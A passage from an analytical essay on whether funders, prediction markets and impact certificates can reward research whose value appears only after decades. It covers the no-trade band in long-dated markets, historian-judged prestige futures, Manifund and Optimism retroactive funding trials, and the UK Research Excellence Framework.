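Newer evidence comes from grant renewals. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far the work departed from the scientist's earlier research and whether its papers had extreme results, good or bad. Depending on the measure, the renewal rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth. The penalty was larger for new investigators, who are hurt most by losing a grant.

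Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since a funder ought to drop projects that are going badly. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that reviewers had been too reluctant to renew risky grants. The measures of risk are based on the first grant's results, so the reviewers may have been reacting partly to disappointing results.

None of these studies randomly assigned real grants of different lengths. Some critics also doubt that slow discoveries need long grants. The research funder Donald Braben has argued that the modern funding system could not have supported Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* replies that Planck took 20 years to find a problem that proved extremely important, rather than spending 20 years on one problem, and that he could have explained his current plans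 to a review panel along the way.

### Curiosity and reputation

Many scientists would say that they work because they enjoy the problem or want their colleagues' respect, not for distant prizes. Bell wrote his proof although CERN had hired him for other work, and Clauser pursued his experiment against his teachers' advice. For people like them, the present-value formula overstates how much delay weakens the incentive, because solving the problem is itself a reward, and they get it as soon as they find the solution.

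But Clauser still needed Townes to find him money and a student. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that most academic laboratories live on outside grants, and that losing them can force a laboratory to dismiss staff and close. They cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme that gave out research money quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. In it, 78% said that they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Many wanted to take on more ambitious programmes or test ideas that others thought unlikely to work. These scientists may not be typical, but they were evidently curious about more than their funding let them study.

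Reputation is a less reliable substitute, because it depends on colleagues, who also have to judge the work before its value is clear. In the 1970s Clauser's experiment gave him a reputation that made it harder to find a job. Curiosity also does not help a funder choose between equally curious applicants, and a drug company will not pay for an 18-year trial out of curiosity.

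## Can a prediction market price a question that resolves in ten or fifty years?

Delay weakens a trader's incentive much as it weakens a researcher's, because money tied up in a contract could have earned a return elsewhere. The lost return hardly matters over a few weeks, but over ten years it deters everyone except traders who think the price is very wrong. Over fifty years, nobody who trades for profit has a reason to take part unless the market pays a good return on the money it holds.

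### How far a trader has to disagree with the price

Take a contract that pays $1 in T years if the answer to a question is yes. It costs q dollars, the buyer pays in full at once, and the market pays no interest. If the buyer could instead have invested the money at a yearly return of r, it would have grown to q × (1 + r)^T. A buyer who cares only about the average return, and who plans to hold the contract to the end, should therefore buy only if

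probability of yes > q × (1 + r)^T

A trader who thinks the price is too high can open a bet against by buying a "no" contract. It costs 1 − q dollars, because one contract of each kind together always pay exactly $1. That purchase makes sense only if

probability of no > (1 − q) × (1 + r)^T

The no-trade band is the range of beliefs at which investing the money elsewhere beats betting either way. At a 5% annual return, money grows by a factor of about 1.63 in ten years. If the price is 0.50, a buyer must therefore think the chance of yes is above 81%, and someone betting against must think it is below 19%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 25% and 75% would both decline to trade.

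The table shows how the limits move apart at a price of 0.50 and a return of 5%.

| Years to resolution | Growth factor | Buyers need a belief above | Bettors against need a belief below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 64% | 36% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 81% | 19% |
| 14 | 1.98 | 99% | 1% |
| 50 | 11.5 | impossible | impossible |

The band is just as wide at other prices, but its position shifts with the price. Below a price of about 0.39, a "no" contract in the ten-year market costs more than 61 cents. Since 61 cents invested at 5% would grow to $1 over the same period, even someone certain of "no" gains nothing by buying one. Likewise, someone certain of "yes" gains nothing by buying a "yes" contract above 0.61.

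A new bet needs two people whose probability estimates differ by more than the growth factor minus 1, which is 63 percentage points over ten years. After a little more than 14 years, the factor passes 2 and the required gap exceeds 100 percentage points, so no bet can be worthwhile for both people.

### Why prices drift towards 50%

Suppose every trader thinks an event two years away has a 10% chance of happening. If they can earn 5% a year elsewhere, none of them will pay more than 9 cents for "yes" or more than 82 cents for "no". The price of "yes" can therefore sit anywhere between 9 and 18 cents without anyone having a reason to correct it. It can be 8 cents too high but only 1 cent too low, because betting against an unlikely event ties up far more money than betting on it. For an event with a 90% chance, the price can be 8 cents too low but only 1 cent too high, so both prices lean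 towards 50%.

*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) traces this bias to the investment returns that traders give up. A trader who thinks a contract is worth 20 cents earns 11% on average by buying it at 18 cents. If the price is 22 cents, betting against it costs 78 cents and earns less than 3% on average. The price is off by 2 cents in both cases, but only the first trade is likely to beat an outside investment.

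Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, make the same prediction from a different assumption. In their model, traders prefer money sooner, for whatever reason, and those whose beliefs are close to the price don't trade. When the price is high, the range of beliefs that keeps traders out extends further above the price than below it, so the market usually loses more buyers than sellers and the price falls. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If traders stay away because of lost investment returns, a market can attract them by matching those returns. If they are impatient, or enjoy betting and want their money back for the next bet, the market has to pay more.

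### Prices on Intrade and Polymarket

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 1,787 markets and 512,612 transactions from Intrade, an online exchange where people bet on sports, politics and other events. They compared the price in each transaction with what eventually happened. Events priced at 0.20 occurred 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 0.80 occurred 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias was larger more than 100 days before a market closed than in its last 100 days, as they had predicted.

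A trader could in principle have exploited this bias by buying every contract priced above 0.50 and betting against every contract priced below it. This would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data, but a trader with a discount rate of 25% would have gained nothing, so the bias could persist if traders were very impatient.

If traders can earn 5% elsewhere, they should pay no more than about 95 cents for a $1 contract that resolves in a year. People paid more, and prices very close to 0 and 1 were about right, which does not fit this reasoning. Page and Clemen suspect that the few people still trading at such prices enjoy gambling or want to influence what others think. Their longest market lasted only 649 days, so the data show the start of the problem but do not directly show what happens over decades.

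More recent prices suggest that much of the bias comes from the wait itself. For months in 2025, traders on the exchange Polymarket could spend about 96 cents on a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance that he would. But a buyer would have earned only about 4.2% for locking up the money for most of a year, so the price also fits traders who were almost certain he would not return. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used near-certain contracts like this one to estimate how much traders discount a payment for each length of wait. Near-certain contracts tended to be cheaper when settlement was further off, and correcting prices for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that effect.

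The estimate assumes that traders had almost no doubt about these outcomes. Gebele and Matthes kept only contracts whose price had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, and dropped those that later reversed sharply. Dropping the reversals makes the remaining outcomes look more certain in hindsight than they may have looked at the time, so the true discount could be smaller.

### Paying traders to wait

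The obvious remedy is to pay traders interest on the money they have committed. Kalshi, an American exchange, began paying 4.05% a year on open positions as well as cash in October 2024. It has since listed a rate of 3.50% on its help page, noting that the rate can change at any time. In September 2025, Polymarket began paying 4% on selected long-dated markets.

Such interest narrows the band but does not close it. The exchanges pay about as much as a savings account, which is too little to attract someone who would otherwise own shares. They also pay it on a position's current value, so a trader who spends $500 on contracts and sees the price halve earns interest on only $250 from then on. Intrade's prices were biased during the years that Page and Clemen studied, even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000. Traders with smaller balances, however, earned no interest.

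Antweiler proposes a more generous version, in which the market operator invests each trader's stake in a portfolio suited to their appetite for risk, and the winner collects the stakes plus any earnings. This makes up for the lost return, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that traders would still have little reason to take part. A trader is rewarded only once for correcting a price, however long the wait, while a slightly better investment compounds every year. At 5% a year, money grows 131-fold in a century. A trader who also spots a contract priced 5% too low ends up with 138 times the original stake, but someone who put the same effort into finding shares that return 6% a year would end up with 339 times.

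An exchange can also release part of a trader's money early. Suppose only one of three rival theories, A, B and C, will win, and a trader holds "no" on A and "no" on B. At least one of those contracts must pay $1, so the exchange can pay that dollar immediately and replace both contracts with a "yes" on C, which is worth exactly the remainder. Polymarket allows this in some markets with several possible winners, and Gebele and Matthes found smaller discounts there. This method doesn't help with a yes-or-no question.

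### A simulation with language-model traders

Interest payments are too recent for anyone to have seen their effect on long questions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) therefore simulates the markets. In each of 400 sessions, ten traders run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 bet on one invented event. Its true probability was either 5% or 95%, which the traders did not know. Each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability, so one who saw 12 successes might estimate 6%. Each began with $10,000, and the prompts described half of them as having a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one.

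After ten rounds of trading, each trader divided any leftover cash between a safe asset and a risky one. In half the sessions the event resolved in four days, too soon for either asset to earn much. In the other half it resolved in two years, over which the safe asset returned 8% and the risky one 20% on average. In 100 of the 200 sessions in each half, traders also earned interest on their contracts at the safe asset's rate.

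| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, with interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of traders' wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Value of all trades | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |
| Final gap between the best buying and selling offers, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

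The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error in the final price without interest but only 0.12 with it, a reduction of about 83%. Interest changed participation much more, raising the share of wealth in contracts from 16.9% to 61.6%. It did not clearly narrow the final gap between buying and selling offers.

Maresca extended Antweiler's model to this set-up, and it predicted a bias of about 6 points, roughly eight times what the simulation produced. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, partly because distant real events are also harder to predict, whereas each simulated trader had equally good information at both horizons. The effect also depends on how the final price is measured. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers instead of the last trade, the longer wait added only 0.40 points, which could have been chance.

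But the design may explain part of the small bias. The outside assets became available only after the last round, so cash had no other use during trading. A trader could correct a wrong price early, sell out before the end and still earn the full 8%. The traders who earned no interest did cut their holdings in the final rounds. In a real two-year market, traders give up returns for every month their money stays there. Maresca had also left out traders with a low tolerance for risk, because they rarely bet in trial runs.

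The traders may have cared less than profit-seeking people would about the return they could earn elsewhere. If an event has a 5% chance of happening and "yes" trades at 8 cents, a "no" contract costs 92 cents and earns about 3% on average over two years, whereas the safe asset paid 8%. A market whose traders accept such low returns will have accurate prices, but an exchange cannot count on finding such traders.

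Modest interest is also mostly enough to keep people trading when a market lasts only two years. Suppose a trader could earn 10% a year in shares and earns 4% on contracts, ignoring the extra risk of shares. Over two years, the shares grow about 12% more than the interest-bearing contracts. Over ten years they grow 75% more, and after fifty years they are worth about 16 times as much. Even with interest, new bets between two such traders would be pointless if the question took more than about 12 years to resolve. The simulated traders also didn't have to worry that the exchange might close before paying, which is a serious risk over fifty years.

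### Long Bets

A website called Long Bets has tried to run wagers over such periods since 2002. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, set it up for questions about technology and society. Anyone can publish a prediction for $50. If someone challenges it, both sides stake the same amount, at least $200 each, for two years or more, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money. The pseudonymous writer Gwern assessed the site in 2017 in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

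After 15 years the site had 29 bets, nine of them finished. The other 20 had about $1.04 million at stake, $1 million of it in a single bet by the investor Warren Buffett that an index of large American companies would outperform hedge funds. Gwern found about 41 published predictions that looked worth betting against, but few or none of the people who made them accepted a bet.

Equal stakes fix the price at 0.50, so the no-trade band applies directly. Gwern guessed that the site's cautious fund earned 3% a year and that a donor could earn 7% elsewhere. A bettor's chance of winning, p, must then satisfy

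2 × p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t

for a bet lasting t years. Over two years the bettor must be 54% sure of winning, and over ten years 73% sure. Past about 18 years, even certainty is not enough. The guess of 3% was generous, because half of the fund's growth went to the foundation. If the stakes earned nothing, the limit would come after just over ten years.

Buffett avoided the problem by putting the stakes in a US Treasury bond, and later in shares of his own company, Berkshire Hathaway, rather than in the fund. His opponent, Ted Seides, conceded in 2017.

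Gwern blames the site's failure on several problems besides low returns. Two people who give a prediction a 40% and a 10% chance disagree a good deal, but they cannot bet with each other at equal stakes because both would bet against it. The website was also close to unusable for several years, and few people had heard of it. We cannot tell from one site's failure which problem mattered most, but public interest in the distant future was not enough to keep the market alive.

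### Selling before the answer arrives

A trader in a long contract could sell early, just as most traders in company shares don't plan to hold them for fifty years. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a contract on whether the world will warm by at least 2 degrees in a century. A trader who expects fast warming buys at 50 cents. After ten years of fast warming, the price has risen to 80 cents, and the trader sells at a profit 90 years before the contract resolves.

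A prediction market can price such a distant question only if evidence arrives before the question resolves. The price of a contract on who will win a presidential election in 2100 would hardly move until the candidates were known. Scientific work with delayed recognition poses the same problem, since traders get very little new information about a paper that almost nobody cites for thirty years.

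Without news, prices depend heavily on noise traders, the economists' term for people who trade for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a hunch or loyalty to a theory. An informed trader can bet against them and wait to be paid if the market settles next month, but if it settles in 2070, the trader has to sell to somebody else first, and the noise traders may still be there. Suppose a well-informed physicist thinks a theory has an 80% chance of success and buys contracts on it at 50 cents. Supporters of a rival theory push the price down to 35 cents over the next two years, and the physicist then has to sell to buy a house. The physicist loses 15 cents a contract, even if the theory later succeeds. Informed people who foresee this will bet less, which gives noise traders more influence over the price.

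*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes replacing one market that resolves in 2030 with a chain of yearly markets, so that traders' bets settle sooner. Traders in the 2024 market would bet on which outcome the 2025 market will favor, traders in 2025 would bet on the 2026 market, and so on. Only the last market would depend on the real event.

Readers of the proposal found faults in it. Suppose the question is whether a die rolled in 2030 will show a six. Everyone expects the later markets to lean towards "no", so prices in markets that pay out only on which way the next one leans would fall to almost zero instead of reflecting the true chance of one in six. An exchange could avoid this by paying out according to the next market's exact price, but traders would then discount the price for the wait again. If everyone knows that the answer in ten years will be yes, and money earns 5% a year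 elsewhere, the last contract is worth 95 cents a year before the end, the one before it 91 cents a year earlier, and the first 61 cents, the same as a single ten-year contract.

The chain frees each trader's money every year, which helps people who fear that the exchange will close or who expect news soon. But it also rewards anyone who can push next year's price. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting system, would also score distant forecasts in stages, partly against later forecasts. It would label scores based on later forecasts as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts.

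### Objections to prediction markets in science

In *Prediction Markets for Science*, Thicke (2017) accepts that biased peer review and unjustified consensus are problems in science but doubts that prediction markets would solve them. One of his reasons is the bias of prices towards 50%. The economist Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of such markets, had imagined Alfred Wegener offering contracts on his theory of continental drift, with an official body of geologists judging them a century later. Thicke replies that these contracts would have been of little use to Wegener because so few people would trade them and their prices would be so distorted.

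In *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that a known distortion is harmless because a reader can reverse it. That is reasonable for a market of a few months. If contracts priced at 0.80 come true 87% of the time, a reader can take 0.80 to mean 87%. Over longer periods, the no-trade band undermines this correction. When everyone believes 10% and the price can rest anywhere between 9 and 18 cents, no formula can recover the belief from the price, and after 14 years there may be no price to correct. Hanson also suggests splitting a question into thousands of tiny outcomes whose probabilities must add up to one. This prevents the market from overpricing all of them at once, but traders still have to wait for their money.

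Thicke also objects that a market needs a question with a checkable answer, which may differ from what people want to know. A contract on measured surface temperature, for instance, is only an approximate bet on global warming. The problem is worse for contracts that take longer to resolve, because whoever writes them has to guess what a future judge will be able to check. Astral Codex Ten describes a question on the Foresight Exchange, a market founded in 1996, about whether the US government would collapse by 2025. In 2021 the price still implied a 20% chance, probably because the rules counted a gold price of $2,500 an ounce as a sign of collapse. Someone writing a contract on Bell's theorem in 1964 would have had a harder task, since nobody then had quantum encryption in mind.

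Thicke also fears that markets would draw scientists towards short-term, measurable research and tempt them to hide data until they had traded on it. Hanson replies to all of these objections that it is easier for every institution to reward short-term accuracy, and that existing ones also distract scientists and give them reasons for secrecy. He says Thicke should therefore compare markets with peer review as it is. This is a fair point, since the departments that turned Clauser away had no stake in being right about his experiment fifty years later. But it shows only that markets share a weakness with existing institutions. Someone who wants to use markets to replace or supplement peer review still needs evidence that they would judge distant value better.

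Saana Jukola and Henrik Roeland Visser argue that peer reviewers give reasons, which authors can use to improve their work, whereas a market produces only a number. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that scientists criticised one another long before peer review became common and would go on doing so. A funder could then read the criticism alongside the price. For a question decades away, though, the criticism would probably be more useful than the price, because a reader can check an argument today but cannot tell whether a price from a market with almost no traders reflects knowledge or noise.

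## Can funders wait and pay for research after its value is known?

A funder who waits for the evidence still needs someone to judge, decades later, what the work was worth. In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, Robin Hanson would give that job to historians. He argues that students, journalists and funders want to be associated with prestigious scientists, and that they judge prestige by crude signs such as past honours. He would instead tie prestige to the rank that careful historians would give a piece of work long after its publication.

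### A jury of historians

Suppose a paper appears in 2026. Traders can buy and sell an asset whose value depends on how historians will rank the paper. In about 2056, a lottery picks a small share of the papers from 2026. Several teams of historians, unaware of one another and using different methods, study each chosen paper and rank it against its contemporaries. The median of their ranks becomes the paper's official rank, and the asset pays more the higher that rank is. If the lottery doesn't pick the paper, the bets on it are void.

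Traders don't have to hold the asset for 30 years, because they can sell it at any time. Long waits still discourage trading unless the market invests the stakes well. Universities and journals could use the price immediately. In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, Hanson hopes that a department whose hiring ignored these prices would have to explain why its professors aren't trading if they know better than the market. One reader feared that researchers would manipulate their data to make their papers look like highly priced ones. Hanson replied that this problem already exists and that his plan need only avoid making it worse.

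There would be perhaps a one-in-three chance that another generation of historians would re-examine these historians' rankings 30 years later. Markets would estimate how closely the later historians will agree with the present ones, and funders would use these estimates to choose which historians to employ. This gives historians a reason to be careful, but there is no final judge. If they expect their successors to share a prejudice, they gain by adopting it.

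Hanson wants the historians to decide how influential a work should have been. They would consider its actual influence, the importance of its topic, the truth and novelty of its claims, and the influence it could have had if more people had noticed it. His reason, given in *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, is that some scholars become influential by being good at academic politics. This standard also works for neglected papers, which the lottery would sometimes assign to historians.

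Their answer would still depend on the date. A panel judging the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen after 30 years would have met in 1965, a year after Bell's proof and almost three decades before the paper's citations rose sharply. It would have needed to recognize the importance of Bell's work when very few physicists did. Hanson offers 30 years only as an illustration and would shorten the wait if science sped up.

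Later judges may also care about different things than we do. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, Hanson would let them apply their own values, because he thinks that would be easier than reconstructing ours. A reader objected that history's winners also shape later opinion, and doubted that an American loyalist of the 1770s would get a fairer hearing today than at the time. Hanson answered that some biases fade, so neglected authors have a better chance with later judges than with their contemporaries. That seems right for questions of fact, where later evidence can vindicate an author. It is less convincing for importance, since later generations will rank research low if they no longer care about its topic, however much it helped people in the meantime.

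### Paying for the judges

The lottery makes careful judgement affordable. If a historical study costs $20,000 a paper, judging 1,000 papers costs $20 million, but judging a random ten costs $200,000. All 1,000 can still have a price today, because nobody knows which ten the lottery will pick. Forecasting researchers use the term "prediction-augmented evaluation" for this combination of cheap predictions for everything and expensive judgements of a few.

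Historians have to judge a random selection of papers. If they judged only papers that had become famous, the price of an obscure paper would reflect how good it would look if it became famous, rather than how good it is. Hanson would let the lottery pick groups of related papers, since a historian who has learned the background to one can judge the others with less work.

The lottery saves money, but it also reduces what traders can expect to gain from studying papers. If it picks 1% of papers, a trader who studies a paper and finds it underpriced has only a 1% chance of having historians judge it. A market could let traders use the same dollar to back bets on many papers, since only bets on the chosen papers will need the money, but traders would still have to study about a hundred papers for each one that historians judge.

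Hanson also relies on compound interest. Shares in large American companies returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1871 and 2021, and at that rate $1 becomes $1 million in 204 years. At 3%, it grows to only about $416 in that time. A fund with a 1% chance each year of losing everything would have about a 13% chance of lasting 204 years.

*Shoulda-Listened Futures* proposes a more modest plan, aimed at scholars who think the world has overlooked them. An author pays $20 for each work, half for a possible evaluation and half to subsidise a betting market on the result. If historians evaluate 1% of the works after a century, they have nearly $20,000 to spend on each at a 3% return, or $339,000 at 6%. After 30 years at 3%, they would have about $2,400 for each, enough for only a much quicker evaluation. To stop historians from rating every work highly out of gratitude for the funding,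 Hanson would have them redistribute a fixed total of attention, so that raising one work's share means lowering another's.

All of this assumes that separate teams would reach similar verdicts. If they disagree widely about obscure papers, the official rank depends largely on which teams took part, and traders have little to predict. Hanson therefore proposes hiring several teams to rank random scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago, to see how their agreement varies with the field, the effort and the time elapsed. Someone could repeat the exercise a decade or two later to measure how much the rankings drift. His later posts still list the test as needing a funder. One reader suggested instead measuring the space that encyclopedias give to each person, as Charles Murray did in *Human Accomplishment*. That would be cheaper, but it measures fame and so misses the neglected work that Hanson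 most wants to find.

### A sale from researcher to investor to funder

Hanson's markets might help a researcher get a job, but they do not pay for the research, as impact certificates are meant to do. In *Certificates of impact*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2014) proposed that anyone who does something useful could issue a certificate for it and sell the certificate. A public statement, such as a line at the end of a paper naming the owner, is enough to create one. The buyer gets the credit for the work and the right to any later payment. In Christiano's example, investors in a malaria vaccine project resell their certificate to a philanthropist, who judges in hindsight what developing the vaccine would have been worth to them and pays that amount.

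Dawn Drescher's *Chaining Retroactive Funders* (2022) gives a numerical example of such a sale. A project costs $1 million. A funder gives it a 10% chance of success and so would value a guaranteed success at up to $10 million. An investor who knows the field better puts the chance at 20%.

The researcher sells the whole certificate to the investor for $1 million and does the work. If the project fails, the investor loses the $1 million and the funder pays nothing. If it succeeds, the funder buys the certificate from the investor. The researcher gets the $1 million either way, but would have to keep part of the certificate to share in the later price.

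The investor needs a high price because each success has to cover about four failures and the wait. The table shows the lowest acceptable price, in millions of dollars, for an investor who cares only about average returns and could earn 7% or 30% a year elsewhere.

| Years until the funder pays | Investor who could earn 7% | Investor who could earn 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
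| 5 | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 68.9 |
| 20 | 19.3 | 950 |

If the funder never offers more than $10 million, the first investor can wait about ten years and the second less than three. Drescher gives a limit of eight or nine years for the second investor, but that calculation compares the profit with the cost of one project and leaves out the money lost on failures.

A funder can wait longer before paying if it invests its money and raises its offer as the fund grows. If the fund also earns 7% a year, but there is a 3% risk each year that the funder disappears or changes its mind, the deal stops being worthwhile for the first investor after about 23 years.

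Both sides gain here only because the investor is better at spotting good projects. If the investor also thought the chance was 10%, even an immediate $10 million payment would only cover the expected losses. The method also doesn't help with safe projects. When the funder is 99% sure of success, it will pay a premium of only about 1% for certainty, which is less than an investor could earn elsewhere in a year. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding* explains that paying afterwards makes sense only if time resolves some uncertainty.

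In Drescher's illustrative timetable for a scientific paper, investors and funders know after two or three years whether the researchers finished it and whether anyone read it, and after ten years most of its value is clear. Drescher accepts that a forgotten paper may matter much later. A funder who buys at year three attracts investors but is again paying for early reception. An early funder could, however, resell the certificate to a later one. Drescher imagines cultured-meat companies promising to buy certificates for useful research if they become rich, so that the last payment comes from those who profited from the work.

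### Gambles that could do harm

An investor in a certificate cannot lose more than the purchase price, even if the project does great damage. Suppose a $1 million project has an even chance of producing a benefit worth $4 million or harm worth $6 million. On average, it does $1 million of net harm, not counting its cost. But if a funder pays $4 million for the good outcome and nobody fines the investor for the bad one, the investor receives an average of $2 million, twice the project's cost.

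A conventional funder that weighed both outcomes beforehand would refuse. Hypercerts, a project that builds software for such certificates, advises against retroactive payment wherever serious harm is possible, because a private scheme open to everyone cannot impose penalties afterwards. Scene Wiki's *Manifund*, a collection of announcements by the organisers of one market, describes their plan to screen out risky projects before investors saw them and to discourage funders from rewarding work that could have done harm, even if it turned out well. This is sensible, but it requires somebody to foresee the danger, and waiting was supposed to spare the funder that kind of forecast.

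### What happened when people tried it

In March 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the prediction-market company Manifold opened an impact market for forecasting projects. Alexander promised to pay at least $20,000 for successful work after six months. His *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects and that five judges then valued the projects' certificates.

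The judges' median valuations totaled $21,125, and at those prices only one project made its investors a profit. An investor had paid a university teacher $300 for the whole certificate of a workshop series, which the judges valued at $7,500. The investor got back 25 times the stake and the teacher got none of the gain, so Alexander invited the teacher to ask for help with his expenses. Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold then raised their own offers for two other projects, which brought the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three. Some of that money went to founders who had kept shares, so investors as a group lost more than the totals suggest.

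In one of the projects, David Rhys-Bernard collected 25,000 forecasts about the effects of seven randomised experiments, and found that forecasters greatly overestimated how closely short-run results track long-run ones. His investors put in $3,000 and got back about $2,000. After six months, the judges could see that he had written a paper and would soon defend his doctorate, but not yet what other people would do with the finding.

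The judges had most trouble valuing an ongoing project, Devansh Mehta's effort to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge thought it could be worth millions if it succeeded and valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Using the median stops one enthusiast from setting the price, but it also gives little weight to a long shot that only one judge understands. Alexander admitted that the judges had ended up making an ordinary forecast. He offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 now and a later valuation that could be anywhere from $0 to $10,000.

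Investors also did not fund some work that the judges liked. Nobody backed The Base Rate Times, a news site built from prediction-market prices, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He paid for it himself, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. The best-funded project received $8,000, but the judges did not particularly want it.

The next market had several funders instead of one. *Manifund Q1 Retro* (2024), from the charity that grew out of Manifold, describes a market for applicants whom Alexander's 2024 grants programme had turned down. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, while the main programme gave $1.35 million directly to 33. Few outside investors had shown interest, so Manifund gave volunteers small budgets, typically $500 each, and about a third of the investment came through them. Securities law was another obstacle, and to avoid needing regulatory approval, the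 organisers paid winnings as money that investors could only donate to charity.

Five funders agreed to consider buying the successful projects in 2025. They were to treat each one as a grant application that was certain to succeed. A fund that would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well would pay $40,000 for one that had gone well. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, Alexander later called this standard "meaningless/underspecified", since judges would be looking at a track record instead of a proposal. One option was to ask experts what the results were worth. He had not yet got to the impact certificates when he announced *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Nobody had broken a promise to pay a fixed sum, but investors had bought claims whose value depended on a rule the funder was still working out.

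Another Manifund trial, for projects useful to Manifold's users, ran from November 2023 to February 2024 and paid $16,000 to 12 projects. Evaluators made monthly offers that covered only the work done so far, and no founder accepted one before the last round. Fewer evaluators took part each month, and the final judgements came a month late. The best projects had received no money from investors. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

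*What happened to impact markets* explains that by 2026 Manifund had decided small trials of impact markets were not worth the complication, though it still believed in the idea for large-scale philanthropy. It suggested that some founders could form ordinary companies instead, so that early backers could buy shares and large charities could pay the company for results. This replaces an unfamiliar certificate with well-tested company law, but someone must still agree to pay for results that have no commercial value. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people have little incentive to do good work in advance if they are unsure anyone will pay for it.

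Manifund also calculated what one of its early grants might have earned. In 2023 it gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a group studying how AI systems develop during training, which later merged into an organisation that received $160 million. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with a fifth of that sum and values the early stake at $7.6 million, though no one paid this amount. The estimate depends on a guess about Timaeus's share and on the assumption that a later funder's enthusiasm proves the work's value. Attracting more money within three years shows that an organisation has persuaded funders, which is usually easier than changing a field.

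These markets lasted months and handled small sums, so they provide little evidence about waits of decades. But even over six months to two years, the organisers struggled to recruit investors and define what they were buying, and longer waits would make both harder.

### Optimism and the results oracle

A larger experiment comes from cryptocurrency. According to EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, a group working with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, proposed a "results oracle" in July 2021, a body whose members vote on what finished projects have been worth. It can pay the people responsible directly or promise to buy a project's tradable tokens at a minimum price. If it buys tokens, people who bought them earlier share in the reward, and the token's price before the vote acts as a forecast of the decision.

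Optimism, a network that makes Ethereum transactions cheaper, adopted the idea to pay for work that benefits its users. RetroPGF Hub's *RetroPGF 2* describes a pledge to devote 20% of Optimism's allocation of its own currency, OP, to these payments. A standing fund is more credible than a promise to find money later, but the value of a fund held in OP can change quickly. When The Defiant's *Optimism Unveils $40M Public Goods Funding Round* reported plans to distribute 30 million OP, worth about $40 million, the currency had risen nearly 20% that day but was still down 15% over the month.

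Some developers did respond to the prospect of payment. The makers of Revoke Cash, a tool for managing permissions on digital wallets, said the scheme let them begin work on public goods without first finding investors. That is a favourable sign, though it comes from people who chose to take part. Software can also attract users within months, whereas a theorist whose work might find a use in 30 years could not rely on being paid in the next round.

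Voting can distort how the money is divided. If each payment were the average of what voters propose, a voter who wanted to raise a project's share from 5% to 10% could ask for far more than 10%. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* recommends a rule that removes the advantage of exaggerating. It adds artificial votes to the real ones, takes the median for each project, and adjusts the artificial votes until the shares add up to the budget. Under this rule, voters can still miss useful work because they have never heard of it.

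### British universities and the effects of old research

The largest public scheme of this kind is the United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework, a periodic assessment of university research that helps decide how public bodies distribute about £2 billion a year. Since 2014 it has included impact case studies, in which universities describe how their research has affected the economy, health, policy or culture. In 2021 universities submitted nearly 6,800 case studies, which accounted for 25% of the overall result, up from 20% in 2014. The effects had to occur between August 2013 and the end of 2020, but the research could date from as early as 2000.

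A British university therefore acts as the investor. It pays the researcher's salary while the work is being done, so the researcher does not have to wait for a reward. The university bears the cost of failures and receives money if the work has an effect within about two decades. That money goes to the university where the research took place, even if the researcher has since moved, and may not raise the researcher's salary.

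The rules favour effects that a university can document. Each university chooses its own case studies and must link a particular piece of research to a change outside academia. This is easy when a new treatment guideline cites a clinical trial. A theorem that changes how other scientists think may have more influence, but effects within academia do not count. Under the same rules, a British university that had employed Bell in 1964 could not have submitted his theorem in the early 1990s, when people began to see practical uses for entanglement, because the research would have been too old.

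The exercise shows that a state can judge thousands of cases and pay according to the results. It is much weaker evidence that the prospect of payment leads anyone to start slow research. Scientists working in 2000 could not have been responding to a reward introduced in the 2014 assessment, so the older cases show only what universities could find when they looked back.

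## Can forecasters be paid before the outcome is known?

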